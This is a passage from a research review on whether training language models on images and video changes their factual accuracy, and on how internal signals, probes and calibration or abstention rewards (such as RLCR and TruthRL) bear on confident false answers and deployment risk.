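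Wu and colleagues estimated that a model trained on images and text needs more total computation than a text-only model to predict ordinary text equally well. The estimated increase was 4.7% with the smallest share of multimodal data, 9.8% with the middle share and 16.9% with the largest.

If a text-only model uses 100 units of computation, a model trained with the largest share of multimodal data needs about 117 units to match it, with 90 going to text and 27 to multimodal data. So the multimodal data replaces about 10 units of text training but uses 27. These figures come from curves fitted across model sizes, so a particular model might need more or less.

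Brown and colleagues trained models with up to 6.4 billion parameters and compared them at equal total computation. They chose a mixture of 70% text and 30% captioned images, which gave the best results on visual questions of the mixtures they tried but slightly worse results on text. Models with an image encoder did clearly better on visual questions than models without one, but both averaged about the same on 12 text-only tests. How images enter the network therefore seems to matter little for text-only questions.

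### The same captions, with the pictures blanked out

The July comparison changes two things at once, because the models trained on images were also trained on the captions and documents that came with them. *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an October study by largely the same team, separated the two. At each of the six sizes, it compared a model that received the images with one that received padding, a fixed vector with no content, in place of every image patch.

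Suppose a caption reads "Two herons on a frozen canal". Both models learn to predict these words at the same position in the sequence and the same point in training, but only one receives an image showing the herons. The models also have the same architecture, settings and amount of data. Apart from chance, any difference between the finished models must come from the content of the images.

This is the cleanest test so far of whether images change a model's answers to typed questions. It shares one weakness with the text-only comparison in *Sight Beyond Text*. Captions without their pictures may train a model to guess, so if the models trained with images do better, this could be partly because the captions alone made the other models worse. The July models trained without multimodal data help check for this.

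The researchers measured the effect on prediction as a relative gap:

gap = (loss with padding − loss with images) / loss with images

If the loss is 2.00 with images and 2.02 with padding, the gap is 1%. On ordinary text, the gap averaged −0.006% and stayed between −0.095% and 0.128%. The images made practically no difference to how well a model predicted text without images.

On the text that accompanied images, the gap was large and grew with training. The widest gap across model sizes rose from 3.6% at the smallest amount of computation to 8.1% at the largest. A tenfold increase in computation multiplied the gap by about 1.8. The models therefore learned a great deal from the pictures, but this helped mainly when a picture was present.

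The result also helps explain the July estimate. If models trained with blank pictures predict ordinary text as well as models trained with real ones, then the words in the multimodal data probably replaced the 10 units of text training.

### Questions of fact

Two of the text tests measure how well the models recall facts. NaturalQuestions uses questions that people typed into Google, and TriviaQA uses questions written by trivia enthusiasts. Many of the answers are names, dates or places. Each prompt included five worked examples before the question, and an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The models in the "padding" and "images" columns were trained on 75 billion tokens of multimodal data.

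| Active parameters | NaturalQuestions: text only | Padding | Images | TriviaQA: text only | Padding | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 million | 7.8 | 7.8 | 7.2 | 12.6 | 14.7 | 17.1 |
| 128 million | 10.7 | 9.1 | 10.0 | 19.6 | 18.8 | 17.9 |
| 340 million | 13.0 | 11.6 | 13.9 | 26.1 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| 590 million | 15.6 | 16.8 | 14.7 | 35.6 | 35.0 | 36.9 |
| 874 million | 17.9 | 18.2 | 18.9 | 40.1 | 39.3 | 39.9 |
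| 3 billion | 22.7 | 23.7 | 23.6 | 56.1 | 56.7 | 57.9 |

Model size affected the scores far more than images did, and images had almost no effect. Averaged over the six sizes, the models with images beat the models with padding by 0.2 points on NaturalQuestions and 0.8 points on TriviaQA. The published scores are consistent with test sets of 3,610 and 720 questions. If those sizes are right, the largest model with images answered two fewer questions correctly on the first test and nine more on the second than the largest model with padding. Chance could easily produce differences of that size.

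Scores also fluctuated during training. On NaturalQuestions, the largest model trained with images fell from 24.1% to 19.6% and rose back to 23.6% in the last 150 billion tokens. Adding more multimodal data had no consistent effect either. At the largest size, the July models scored 23.5% on NaturalQuestions with 25 billion multimodal tokens and 21.4% with 50 billion. On TriviaQA they scored 57.9% and 57.5%, slightly above the text-only model's 56.1%, which is at most a hint of a benefit.

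When trained to predict captions for blank pictures, the largest model scored slightly higher than the text-only model on both tests of factual recall. This padding therefore doesn't seem to hide a benefit or create a false one here.

The two studies are not independent evidence. The October models with images have the same language scores as the July models with 75 billion multimodal tokens, so the October study added a control to existing runs rather than repeating the experiment.

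### Reasoning about space

Training on images did seem to help models answer written questions about where things are. The July study used the two text-only parts of the SpatialEval test, in which the model reads about a maze or a map. When trained with 75 billion multimodal tokens, the largest model scored 41.4%, compared with 36.0% for the text-only model.

Wu and colleagues say this advantage grows with model size, but it was nine points at 590 million active parameters and less than half a point at 874 million. The text-only model had scored 40.3% at the previous checkpoint, 25 billion tokens before its training ended. Most of the final five-point lead would disappear if that score were used instead.

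The October study tested this more thoroughly, with 15 benchmarks in six groups. At the final checkpoint, the largest model scored 44.25% with images and 39.87% with padding. This 4.4-point lead was unusually large. The lead was 2.4 points at the previous checkpoint and averaged about 1.9 points over all 13. At three earlier checkpoints, the model with padding was very slightly ahead.

Three kinds of task account for nearly all of that average. Images raised scores by 2.9 points on finding objects in a described scene, 3.0 on following routes and 5.2 on planning how to build a block tower. On spatial relations, geometry and physical common sense, the average difference was within 0.6 points of zero.

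In one planning problem, ten separate blocks must be stacked into a tower in a particular order. The largest model with images listed 18 legal moves that built the whole tower from the bottom up. The model with padding stopped after six legal moves, with only one of the nine required placements correct. Over all the tower problems, the model with images succeeded 27.6% of the time and the model with padding 21.0%.

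The two models also failed in different ways. The model with padding more often gave a legal plan that didn't reach the goal (1,121 responses, compared with 523), and many of these plans were too short. The model with images more often broke the rules (882 responses, compared with 427), typically by trying to pick up a block that had another on top of it. It was better at planning the whole tower but still made many mistakes about which blocks were free to move.

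A model can also make false statements before reaching a correct final answer. In one route problem, a move down should have led to the wallaby. The model with images treated it as a move to the right and then put several animals in the wrong places, but still gave the correct destination. The researchers read all 12 models' first responses to eight problems. Of the 27 with an accepted answer, nine contained serious reasoning errors. The sample is too small to estimate how often this happens, but it shows that higher accuracy doesn't guarantee fewer false statements in the text a user reads.

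*A Failure of Imagination* found no such spatial gains in released models whose image training was added later. They were no better than text-only models at working out what a program would draw. The results may differ because of when image training began or because of the tasks, since counting shapes from coordinates is unlike following a route.

### Video, and the trouble with captions

The studies by Wu's team used only still images. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) also tried video in *Beyond Language Modeling*. Yann LeCun, who argues that AI should learn from the physical world, co-wrote the paper.

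The language network, which had 1.5 billion active parameters, started from scratch, but the encoder that turned frames into vectors was pretrained and stayed fixed. The network learned to predict text as usual. For images and video frames, it learned to recover the clean vectors from noisy versions, so the loss covered what a scene looks like as well as the words.

One model trained on 520 billion tokens of text. Others trained on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of other data, such as uncaptioned video or captioned images. The measure was perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 13 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely ones.

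On new text of the same kind as the training text, the model trained with video did slightly better than the text-only model, while the model trained with captioned images had the highest perplexity of all the mixtures. On a collection of notes that differed more from the training text, every multimodal model did worse than the text-only one, though the video model came closest. Adding video therefore did little harm to the model's language ability, apart from a small loss on unfamiliar kinds of text.

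Tong and colleagues suspect that captions cause the damage because they don't read like ordinary text. To test this, they turned 100,000 samples from each collection into vectors and measured how far the average caption was from the average web text. The distance was 0.196 for captions collected from the web, 0.215 for those from a stock-photo library and 0.286 for captions that an AI model had rewritten. Collections further from web text raised perplexity more, especially on the notes.

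The experiment covers only three collections, which differ in more than caption style, and it lacks a model trained on the captions without the pictures. The October study makes that comparison with other data, and its finding that real and blank pictures lead to the same loss on ordinary text supports the conclusion that pictures aren't the cause. In the July study, the multimodal data even replaced some of the text training. That data included whole web documents with pictures, which Tong and colleagues did not use and which are closer to ordinary text than captions are.

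The design of the network also matters. By default, Tong and colleagues gave words and images partly separate weights, which limits how much video can interfere with language and perhaps how much it can help. Perplexity was 15.9 when all the weights were shared and 15.1 when some were separate. In another comparison, with equal computation, a multimodal model had lower perplexity than a text-only one in one design (13.3 against 13.6) and higher perplexity in another (12.3 against 12.0). These differences are too small to show much about the effect of images themselves.

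Perplexity is also a poor guide to factual reliability because it averages over every token, and few tokens in ordinary text are rare names or dates. A model could become noticeably worse at recalling birthdays with hardly any change in perplexity. Tong and colleagues did not ask their models text-only factual questions.

Video did teach the models something about how scenes change. The researchers trained them to predict what a robot would see after a given movement and used the predictions to plan routes. Adding 50 billion tokens of ordinary video to 50 billion tokens of robot data worked better than doubling the robot data. This result fits LeCun's argument about skills, but it doesn't show whether the models would describe a falling glass more accurately.

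Hwang, Shen and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing that in *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video*. They trained a finished language model with 1.7 billion parameters on seven million video clips without captions, then gave it the same visual instruction tuning as a copy that had not seen the clips. On PIQA, which asks which of two methods would achieve an everyday physical goal, the two models scored 72.2% and 72.3%. Training the model to predict captions of the next frame instead of the frame itself lowered the average score on text tests by 1.5 points, which again suggests that captions are the problem.

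Both video experiments sampled frames too far apart to capture many fast events. Tong and colleagues used one frame per second, and Hwang and colleagues used one every five seconds. A glass knocked off a table hits the floor in less than half a second, so most such falls would happen between frames.

### What the grounding and incentive views predicted

If the grounding view is right, training on images should change accuracy little on names and dates, and improve it more on things that people see but seldom write down. The first prediction held. The second is harder to judge because none of these experiments tested the facts that reporting bias should distort most, such as what color sheep usually are or which of two tools is longer.

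PIQA is the nearest test, and its results don't support the idea. The largest October model scored 77.8% with images and 78.6% with padding, and the July text-only model scored 78.4%. However, PIQA questions may be too easy to answer from written advice to show what text leaves out. The largest gain in common sense was on a test about social situations, where the scores were 63.0% with images and 58.7% with padding. The text-only model scored 60.2% on that test, so some of the gap may come from the padded model doing unusually badly.

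The gains in spatial reasoning offer more support for the grounding view. They suggest that pictures can teach a model to keep track of an arrangement of objects, and that the model can apply this skill to a written description. But a spatial problem supplies all the facts needed to solve it, so a model could get better at these problems and still invent a stranger's birthday as often as before.

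The incentive view also predicted flat scores on trivia, since photographs rarely contain the missing facts, so the trivia results can't decide between the two views. The spatial results can't either, because on the incentive view, written descriptions of the pictures should have helped as much as the pictures did, and the model with padding received no descriptions beyond the original captions.

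The trivia results do count against the broader claim that learning from images makes a model more truthful in general. If images gave language models a better understanding of the world that carried over to all kinds of facts, some improvement should have appeared in a comparison that used 75 billion tokens of multimodal data and kept training otherwise identical.

This conclusion applies to small models. They had three billion active parameters and learned from 250 billion tokens of text, while leading models are far larger and learn from trillions of tokens. A larger model might learn more facts from pictures, or it might learn fewer because its text had already supplied them. In the October study, the gap on ordinary text stayed near zero at every amount of computation, so there is no sign of a benefit starting to appear, but the study covered a narrow range. The researchers also trained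 each model only once, so differences of one or two points mean little.

A bigger limitation of the studies is that Wu's team tested models right after pretraining and scored their factual answers only as right or wrong. An invented answer, a hedged one and "I don't know" would all have counted as wrong. The incentive view predicts that training on images leaves a model as likely to guess as before, and that prediction remains untested. Once developers have trained them to follow instructions, two models with the same TriviaQA score could still differ greatly in how often they say they don't know.

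## Whether models can tell what they do not know

Whether a model invents an answer or admits ignorance may depend on whether it has an internal signal that it lacks the answer. Without such a signal, it can reduce confident falsehoods only by learning more facts or by abstaining more or less at random. If the signal exists, many confident falsehoods are failures to act on it, and developers could prevent them by changing the later stages of training, without any new kind of data.

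### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a signal in two Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and dropped the rest. They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activity at the last token of each name into separate features. They scored each feature by the share of names of one kind that activated it, minus the share of the other kind. For example, a feature that activates on 80% of unknown names and 10% of known ones would score 0.7.

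Some features responded almost entirely to known names, and others almost entirely to unknown ones, whatever the category. In the smaller Gemma model, one feature was active for Michael Jordan, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", and another for "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers.

To find out whether these features affect answers, the researchers added them to the model's activity by force, a technique called steering:

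new activity = old activity + α × direction of the feature

They set the steering strength α to about twice the normal size of the activity at that layer. Steering with the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma model refuse to answer nearly every question about unknown entities, and even a question about a famous basketball player. Steering with the "known" feature made it invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. When they edited the weights so that no part of the model could write to the "unknown" direction, it refused much less often.

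The researchers found the features in a version of Gemma trained only to predict text, but the features also changed the behavior of the chat version. Pretraining therefore seems to give a model a record of which names are familiar, which later training can connect to declining to answer. That connection is imperfect, because when the researchers asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned toward "yes" even for unknown ones.

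### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they gave the model the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked the same thing as a user's question in a chat, it apologized and said that it had no record of such a person. They explain the difference in four steps:

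1. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, so declining is the default.
2. An unfamiliar name strengthens these features.
3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" ones.
4. With the refusal suppressed, features related to the person and the question determine the answer ("Basketball").

Interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers boosted the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave replies like "Underspecified". But boosting the "unknown name" features did not make it decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they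 have found only part of the mechanism. They also chose their examples from successes, since their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The account explains one kind of confident falsehood well. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it answered that it could not confidently name one. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, and when the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Haiku also declined to name a paper by Karpathy.

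So the signal responds to the name rather than to the particular fact in question. A model's training text may include a great deal about Adam Kalai's research without ever giving his birthday. If this account is right, models should invent details most readily about people who are familiar enough to suppress the refusal but not famous enough for the fact to appear often in the training text.

An "I don't know" feature can also be active when the model does know the answer. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports that telling a model to play a child strengthened such a feature, even for a question the model could normally answer. The feature may therefore reflect what the speaker in the conversation should be able to answer, as well as what the model has learned.

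### Strong pushes and normal activity

Steering shows that a feature can change a model's behavior, but not that the model relies on it in ordinary use. A change twice as large as the feature's normal activity might affect behavior by disrupting something else. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) therefore repeated the Gemma experiments with smaller, more natural changes.

They first confirmed the original result. On 400 questions about unknown entities, strong steering raised abstention from 33% to 79%. They then set the "unknown" feature to a value near the top of its normal range, at the name's last token only. Abstention rose by 1.5 percentage points, which chance could explain. At a value far above the normal range, abstention rose by 12 points.

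Che and Li ran a similar test on the "known" feature. Gemma answered more accurately when a question used a video game's usual name, *Battlefield Play4Free*, than when it used the abbreviation "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, the usual name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the model's whole internal state at the usual name into the other question raised accuracy by 10.6 points. Copying only the feature's value made no difference, so the information that improved accuracy was elsewhere in that state.

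Next, they paired questions about known and unknown entities and swapped values between them. "Installing" puts the value from the unknown entity into the question about the known one, which should make the model decline to answer more often. "Removing" does the reverse. The table gives each result as a share of the natural difference in abstention between the two kinds of question, which was 28 points in Gemma and 45 in Llama. The last two rows use the average difference in the model's activity between known and unknown names, which combines many features.

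| What Che and Li swapped | Effect of installing | Effect of removing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, "unknown" feature | 12% | 7% |
| Gemma, "known" feature | 5% | 20% |
| Gemma, average difference | 27% | 61% |
| Llama, average difference | 89% | 7% |

None of the four results for single features is clearly different from zero. In Llama, installing the average difference raised abstention by about 40 points, nearly as much as an unknown name would. Removing it lowered abstention by only about 3 points, perhaps because later parts of the model compensated for the change. These models have internal information about what is unfamiliar, and it can affect whether they answer. But this information seems to be spread across the network, so a developer probably can't fix confident falsehoods by strengthening one feature. Che and Li also cite a 2026 replication on a Qwen model, in which steering a single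 feature did not improve calibration.

### A refusal can follow the wording of the question

A model might also decline to answer because of a cue in the question rather than because it lacks the answer. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested this with 784 questions in three groups: well-known facts, obscure facts that were probably in the training text, and events after the training data ended. Without the obscure facts, a classifier that only spotted recent dates would seem to detect ignorance.

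The main model, Qwen3-1.7B, answered 30% of the questions correctly and 51% wrongly, and declined 19%. All 147 refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, nearly all of which named a year. It got two-thirds of the obscure questions wrong and did not decline a single one. Asked who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars, for example, it confidently named the wrong man. (It was Rod Steiger.)

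Kazei then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on the model's state just before it produced its first word. To check whether the probes were picking up more than the question, he compared them with classifiers that saw only the question's text and basic facts about it, such as its subject. In Qwen, the probes were 7 points more accurate at predicting whether the model would refuse or answer wrongly. They were at most 3 points better at predicting whether an answer would be correct, which is within the noise. So the model's state helped predict refusals, but it did little to predict errors beyond what the question did.

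Steering Qwen toward refusal changed the opening words of most of its wrong answers, but only about a third of them became real refusals. In the rest, the model still gave an answer. Forcing it to begin with the same words worked equally well. Steering the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers and left correct answers intact. This suggests that the steering direction controls how a reply begins and has little to do with what the model knows.

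Llama 3.2 3B did much better. On two sets of trivia questions, its probes predicted correctness 21 to 25 points better than the text classifiers did, and they kept about 81% of that advantage on questions from a different set. Kazei points out that Meta trained Llama 3 to decline questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly, and says the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. But Ferrando and colleagues quote a statement in the Gemma 2 report that the model's training data included examples that encourage refusals. If training explains the difference, the key factor may be whether the model was trained to refuse the questions that it gets wrong itself. Only an experiment that varied this training in one model could settle the question.

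### Reading errors from internal states

Other studies have reported much better results from probes. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of at least 0.997 on one common test set and 0.904 to 0.925 on TruthfulQA. An AUROC is the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

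High scores on prepared pairs of right and wrong answers can be misleading, because the model did not write those answers and a warning system has to work on text the model generates. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), a probe direction scored 0.943 on such pairs but 0.477, no better than chance, on text that the model had generated.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, built a simple probe. For each of 50 questions, they took the model's internal state after the correct answer and subtracted its average state after the wrong ones. They averaged these differences to get a direction, and a new answer scores higher the further its state lies along that direction. The probe detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the probability the model gave to the answer. At 0.693, the probe would still rank a right answer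 below a wrong one about three times in ten.

The direction also depended on the type of question. In two of three small models, the directions for science questions, school biology and popular misconceptions were nearly at right angles, so a high score on one barely helped predict the score on another. A direction learned from science questions did not work on TruthfulQA. The paper also appears under the title *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which suggests a more cautious conclusion than the claim that correctness is a direction.

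*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tries to reconcile the conflicting results by proposing that models contain some directions that track truth in general and others that do so in only one domain. This would explain why, in earlier research it cites, probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on new data, while training on more than 40 datasets made them much more robust. The paper also cites evidence that when researchers told a model to deceive, probes tracked the answer the model had been told to give rather than the true one.

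A probe that detects errors may not be measuring the model's self-knowledge. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) proposes that the signal has two sources, information flowing from the key words of the question and information in the finished answer, and another system could detect the second. *Grounding Probes* (2026) found that one model's internal states are enough to detect unsupported answers written by a different model. It tested whether answers were faithful to a given source, so the observing model could compare the answer with the document. Such a probe is useful for catching errors, but its success is not evidence that the model that wrote the answer had any internal signal that it was wrong.

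### Rewarding stated confidence

Whether or not researchers can find the signal, training can test whether a model is able to use it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this with a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons about a question, answers it, considers how uncertain the answer is, and then states its confidence q as a number between 0 and 1. Its reward is

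R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns −0.81, and the same answer with 10% confidence earns −0.01.

It might seem that a model could do well by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and saying so. To see why this doesn't pay, let p be the probability that the answer is correct. The average reward then simplifies to

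p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero when the stated confidence equals the true probability, so for any answer, accurate confidence gives the highest average score. The remaining term, p², is largest for the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average if the model states 60% confidence, but only 0.20 if it states 100%. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero scores 0.

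The shape of the penalty affects which answers score best. With the logarithmic penalty that language models minimize in pretraining, a guess honestly reported at 50% confidence would score −0.19 on average, less than a deliberately wrong answer.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers depend on combining two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighting each group by its size.

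| Training | HotpotQA: correct | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other tests: correct | Six other tests: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR removed nearly all the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than a point. On the other tests, which included SimpleQA and TriviaQA, it halved the error compared with the model that had only been pretrained, while training with the ordinary reward increased the error. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was still large, at 21 points, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

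Most of the improvement came from the reward. The model trained with the ordinary reward lowered its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34 when asked to analyze its uncertainty first. RLCR reached 0.09 even without that analysis.

The experiment also compared stated confidence with a probe on the final layer of the model trained with the ordinary reward. The probe distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.55 on HotpotQA and 0.53 elsewhere, while the RLCR-trained model's stated confidence reached 0.69 and 0.68. Training can therefore make a model's stated confidence more informative than a simple probe of internal state.

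RLCR teaches a model to attach a confidence score to each answer, not to leave questions unanswered. The user or developer must decide which scores are too low to accept. A false answer marked "20% confident" is no longer a confident falsehood, provided the user sees the score.

### Rewarding abstention

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, the same scoring AA-Omniscience uses. The model wrote several replies to each training question, and training reinforced the ones with above-average rewards. This favored correct answers if there were any, and otherwise favored abstentions over wrong answers. When the reward instead treated abstentions as wrong answers, the model soon stopped abstaining.

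They trained on one set of questions and tested on four. The table gives average results for Llama 3.1 8B answering from memory, with abstentions calculated as the remainder.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond Meta's own | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" for questions it always failed | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
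| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

TruthRL cut wrong answers by more than half, but the model abstained on 48.5% of all questions. Its share of correct answers was only 5.7 points lower than with the right-or-wrong reward, whereas abstaining at random on that many questions would have lowered it by about 18 points. The model must therefore have had some usable sign of which answers were likely to be wrong.

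The comparison with fine-tuning shows that the training method matters. The third model in the table was fine-tuned to say "I don't know" to questions it had failed 256 times in a row. It abstained almost as often as the TruthRL model, but gave far fewer correct answers and more wrong ones. Wei and colleagues suggest that such fixed labels become outdated as the model learns during training.

In the second row, fine-tuning on definite answers without images eliminated abstention and raised the share of wrong answers by 22 points. Visual instruction tuning that uses only definite answers could therefore increase confident falsehoods, regardless of what the model learns from the images.

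Developers can also adjust how readily a model abstains. In another experiment, Wei and colleagues gave the model retrieved documents to consult and varied the reward for abstaining on the training benchmark. With a reward of −0.5, the model answered 27% of the questions wrongly and abstained on 15%. With +0.5, it answered 16% wrongly and abstained on 34%, but its correct answers fell from 58% to 51%. Because only the reward changed, this result strongly supports the incentive view, at least in small models.

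### Calibration when an image replaces the words

In *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-1.5 the same questions about 4,500 pictures, presented in different forms. Given the original pictures, the model answered 88% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.088. When detailed written descriptions replaced the pictures, accuracy fell to 72% and calibration error rose to 0.254, because the model stayed confident while making more mistakes.

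Some loss of accuracy is expected because a description leaves out details. But when the researchers had an image generator draw a new picture from the same description, accuracy recovered to 84% and the calibration error fell to 0.149. The new picture could not restore the missing details, although the generator may have filled some in with plausible guesses. So LLaVA's confidence depends partly on the form of the input, not only on how much information it contains. A picture does not guarantee good calibration, however, since the error was 0.305 on science questions with their original images.

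In their comparison most relevant to image training, Kim and colleagues also gave the same text-only multiple-choice questions to LLaVA and to Vicuna, the language model it was built from. Accuracy fell from 53.9% in Vicuna to 39.8% in LLaVA, and calibration error rose from 0.20 to 0.42. Two other ways of measuring confidence gave smaller errors for both models, but LLaVA was still clearly worse.

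Some of the increase in calibration error follows from the lost accuracy, because the error rises when a model makes more mistakes with the same confidence. But accuracy fell by 14 points, while calibration error rose by 22. If both models were overconfident at every confidence level, LLaVA's average confidence must have risen from about 74% to 82%.

This is evidence that image training can damage calibration on typed questions, but it does not show that the images themselves cause the damage. The accompanying text or the extent of the tuning could also be responsible, as in *Sight Beyond Text*. Kim and colleagues did not test for this by training a copy of Vicuna on the same text without the pictures. Their second pair, from the Qwen family, shows a smaller rise in error, from 0.03 to 0.08. But it compares a model that had only been pretrained with one that had also been trained to follow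 instructions, and instruction training can worsen calibration by itself.

The damage also seems fairly easy to repair. Making all of LLaVA's probabilities less extreme by adjusting a single number reduced its error from 0.42 to about 0.10 without changing any answers. Kim and colleagues added a small network that uses the text of the question to generate stand-ins for the missing image vectors. This reduced the error to 0.04 and raised accuracy to 62%, which is higher than Vicuna's, so the network did more than restore what LLaVA had lost. The network had been trained on 2,000 questions of the same kinds, and a similar one might have helped Vicuna too.

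### Whether the signal of ignorance carries over to pictures

*VL-Calibration* (2026) applies calibration training to images, teaching a model to state one confidence score for what it sees and another for its reasoning. The trained model still gave some wrong answers with high confidence, most often because it had misread the image or described something that wasn't there. Having two scores helps only if the visual score falls when the model makes these errors.

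*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) casts doubt on whether such scores reflect the model's reasoning. When the researchers varied parts of that reasoning, Qwen3-VL-8B's stated confidence in what it had seen barely changed in roughly 64% to 73% of cases. After VL-Calibration, that rose to 70% to 79%. A score like this can closely match average accuracy if the model has learned which kinds of question are hard, but it gives little warning when the model makes an unusual mistake on an easy question.

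Models may also have an internal signal that predicts errors on image questions. *HALP* (2026) trains probes to predict errors before a model writes its first word, using 10,000 questions from six image tests. But separate probes for text and image questions would not show that a model uses the same signal for both.

Gemma's familiarity features might not respond to photographs, because they respond at the last token of a name, and a photograph contains no such token. The LLaVA models that Venhoff and colleagues studied identified a picture's subject too late in their processing to recall some facts about it, and perhaps also too late to register whether it was familiar. Researchers could test this by checking whether a photograph of Michael Jordan activates the same features as his name, and whether a photograph of a stranger activates the "unknown" ones.

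Researchers could also test whether image training changes abstention by asking matched models, trained with and without pictures, about facts the models don't know. Kim and colleagues come closest to this test, but their typed questions were multiple-choice, and they measured the probabilities of the options, not whether the model would decline to answer.

### Indifference to truth, reconsidered

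The Haiku experiments are evidence against the strongest form of Hicks, Humphries and Slater's claim that chatbots are indifferent to truth. Before the model answers, one part of its activity pushes it toward declining, and another part, triggered by a familiar name, suppresses the first. Under Fisher's definition, whether a system is bullshitting depends on whether it has checked its answer. Recognizing a name is a crude check on whether an answer is likely to be available, so the false answer about Karpathy looks more like the result of a failed check than of no check.

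But the check is for whether the model is familiar with the subject, not whether the sentence it then writes is true. Once Haiku began answering the question about Karpathy, it produced a plausible title, much as the bare text about Batkin produced "Pickleball". Kazei's results also fit indifference better, since Qwen declined questions that mentioned recent years but never declined obscure ones, which it answered wrongly.

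TruthRL is harder to reconcile with the view that language models are indifferent to truth. If changing the reward makes a model withhold mainly the answers it would have got wrong, its earlier readiness to guess was not a fixed property of predicting text. That would hold even if, as supporters of the view can argue, the trained model responds to its reward without caring about truth. The Bullshit Index would not fully capture the change from guessing to withholding, because it does not measure whether a model declines to answer when it has no reliable belief to report.

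## What this means for judging the risk of deployment

Training like TruthRL can lower the number of false answers a model gives. How far that lowers the risk of deploying the model depends on what people do with the answers. A simple estimate multiplies four factors:

harms = N × f × (1 − c) × h

where:

- N is the number of answers the model gives;
- f is the share of those answers that are false;
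- c is the share of false answers that someone catches before acting on them;
- h is the share of uncaught false answers that cause harm.

A hypothetical chatbot gives 100,000 answers a day, of which 5%, or 5,000, are false. Users catch 20% of the false answers and miss the other 4,000. If 1% of those cause harm, the chatbot gives 40 harmful answers a day. The table changes one factor at a time.

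| Change | Harms per day |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| 2.5% of answers are false, not 5% | 20 |
| Users catch 90% of false answers, not 20% | 5 |
| 10% of uncaught errors are harmful, not 1% | 400 |
| The chatbot gives a million answers, not 100,000 | 400 |

The same model, with the same benchmark score, could cause 5 harms a day in one product and 400 in another. A model that made half as many errors would cause 200 harms a day, five times as many as the original chatbot, if it answered questions about drug doses, where perhaps 10% of uncaught errors do harm.

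The formula uses averages, so it can underestimate harm. Of the 5,000 false answers, 50 would do harm if users believed them. If users catch 20% of every kind of error, they miss 40 of those 50. But if the 1,000 errors they catch are all obvious and harmless, they miss all 50. The formula also treats every harm as equal, so 40 missed buses count as much as 40 overdoses. An assessor would need to weight harms by severity.

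f has to be measured on questions like the ones users will ask, so a hallucination rate from a deliberately hard test like AA-Omniscience can't be used. Measuring a low error rate also takes many questions. If a tester checks 300 answers and finds no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence), which would mean 1,000 false answers a day from the hypothetical chatbot.

### Invented cases in court filings

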